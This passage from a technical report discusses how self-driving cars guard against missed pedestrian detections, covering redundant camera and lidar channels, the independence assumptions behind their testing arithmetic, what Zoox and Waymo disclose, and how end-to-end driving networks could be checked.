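A designer can also avoid estimating reliability while the car is driving by giving it two or more separate perception channels, assuming fixed worst-case errors for each, and making the car brake if any channel reports an obstacle. The rules proposed at Mobileye require at least two independent subsystems, and the certified perception described earlier adds a separate check of the lidar points.

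Using two detection channels can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, independently of each other, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. The developer can show that a channel misses at most one in 1,000 by testing it in 3,000 encounters without a miss. Showing the combined rate directly would take 3 million encounters.

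The calculation holds only if the camera and lidar miss pedestrians independently. If 5% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss, such as a van that blocks both views, one pedestrian in 20,000 goes undetected by both, about 50 times as many as if the misses were independent. To show that such shared misses are rare enough, the developer would need almost as many encounters as for the direct test.

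If the car brakes whenever either channel detects a pedestrian, it also brakes for both channels' false detections. If each channel causes one needless stop in 100 hours, the car makes about two in that time. Aslam and colleagues object that with redundancy alone, the car still has to work out which channel is right. It can brake for a possible pedestrian nearby without knowing which is right, but it can't brake for every faint detection further away. Independent channels therefore offer the best protection for someone the main detector misses, while a continuous score suits early, gentle slowing better.

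### What companies disclose

Companies that operate driverless cars publish little about how they handle doubtful detections. Schubert and colleagues cite a 2021 safety report by Zoox, a robotaxi company, which describes a "robot monitor". The monitor keeps an overall assessment of the vehicle's hardware and software, detects faults and coordinates backup systems. They also cite a 2021 Waymo report and say that Waymo applies comparable principles.

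These descriptions concern the health of the vehicle and don't show whether either company scores individual pedestrian detections or keeps a larger distance when a detection is doubtful. Schubert and colleagues assume the companies have defined procedures for choosing what to monitor but know of no public ones. Research projects have published more about their goals than their results. AITHENA, for example, describes its planned pedestrian detection system but gives no results.

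The new UN rules could produce better evidence because they require manufacturers to record safety-relevant data and report on how their cars perform. Regulators will be able to use this information, but the public may not see it.

### When one network does everything

End-to-end driving systems use a single network to turn sensor data directly into a trajectory. They don't need a list of pedestrians, so there may be no detection to score and no reported position from which to keep a distance. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that these systems raise doubts about the need for separate functions, but argue that modules are still necessary because they are more transparent and engineers can update or replace them individually.

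A developer could train the network to output boxes around pedestrians as well as a path. But the network might draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through them, or avoid them without drawing a box, so a high trust score for the box would reveal little about whether the path is safe.

Scoring the path directly is also difficult. In the earlier audit of the path planner VAD, monitors performed close to chance within sharp turns.

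A separate detector or lidar check offers more protection. Earlier versions of the Dependability Cage monitored the whole driving system, for example by checking that the zone around the car was free of obstacles. A barrier function could also overrule a path that comes too close to a pedestrian, but it needs the pedestrian's position. The car's safety then depends on the separate detector's reliability, and that detector would need the same kind of specification as one in a modular car.

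Without a separate check, the developer has to test the network's driving as a whole, and every new version weakens the previous evidence. The UN rules don't prohibit this, since the assessment covers the entire driving task. A manufacturer could in principle win approval for an end-to-end car by showing that it avoids pedestrians, without measuring how reliably it detects them.
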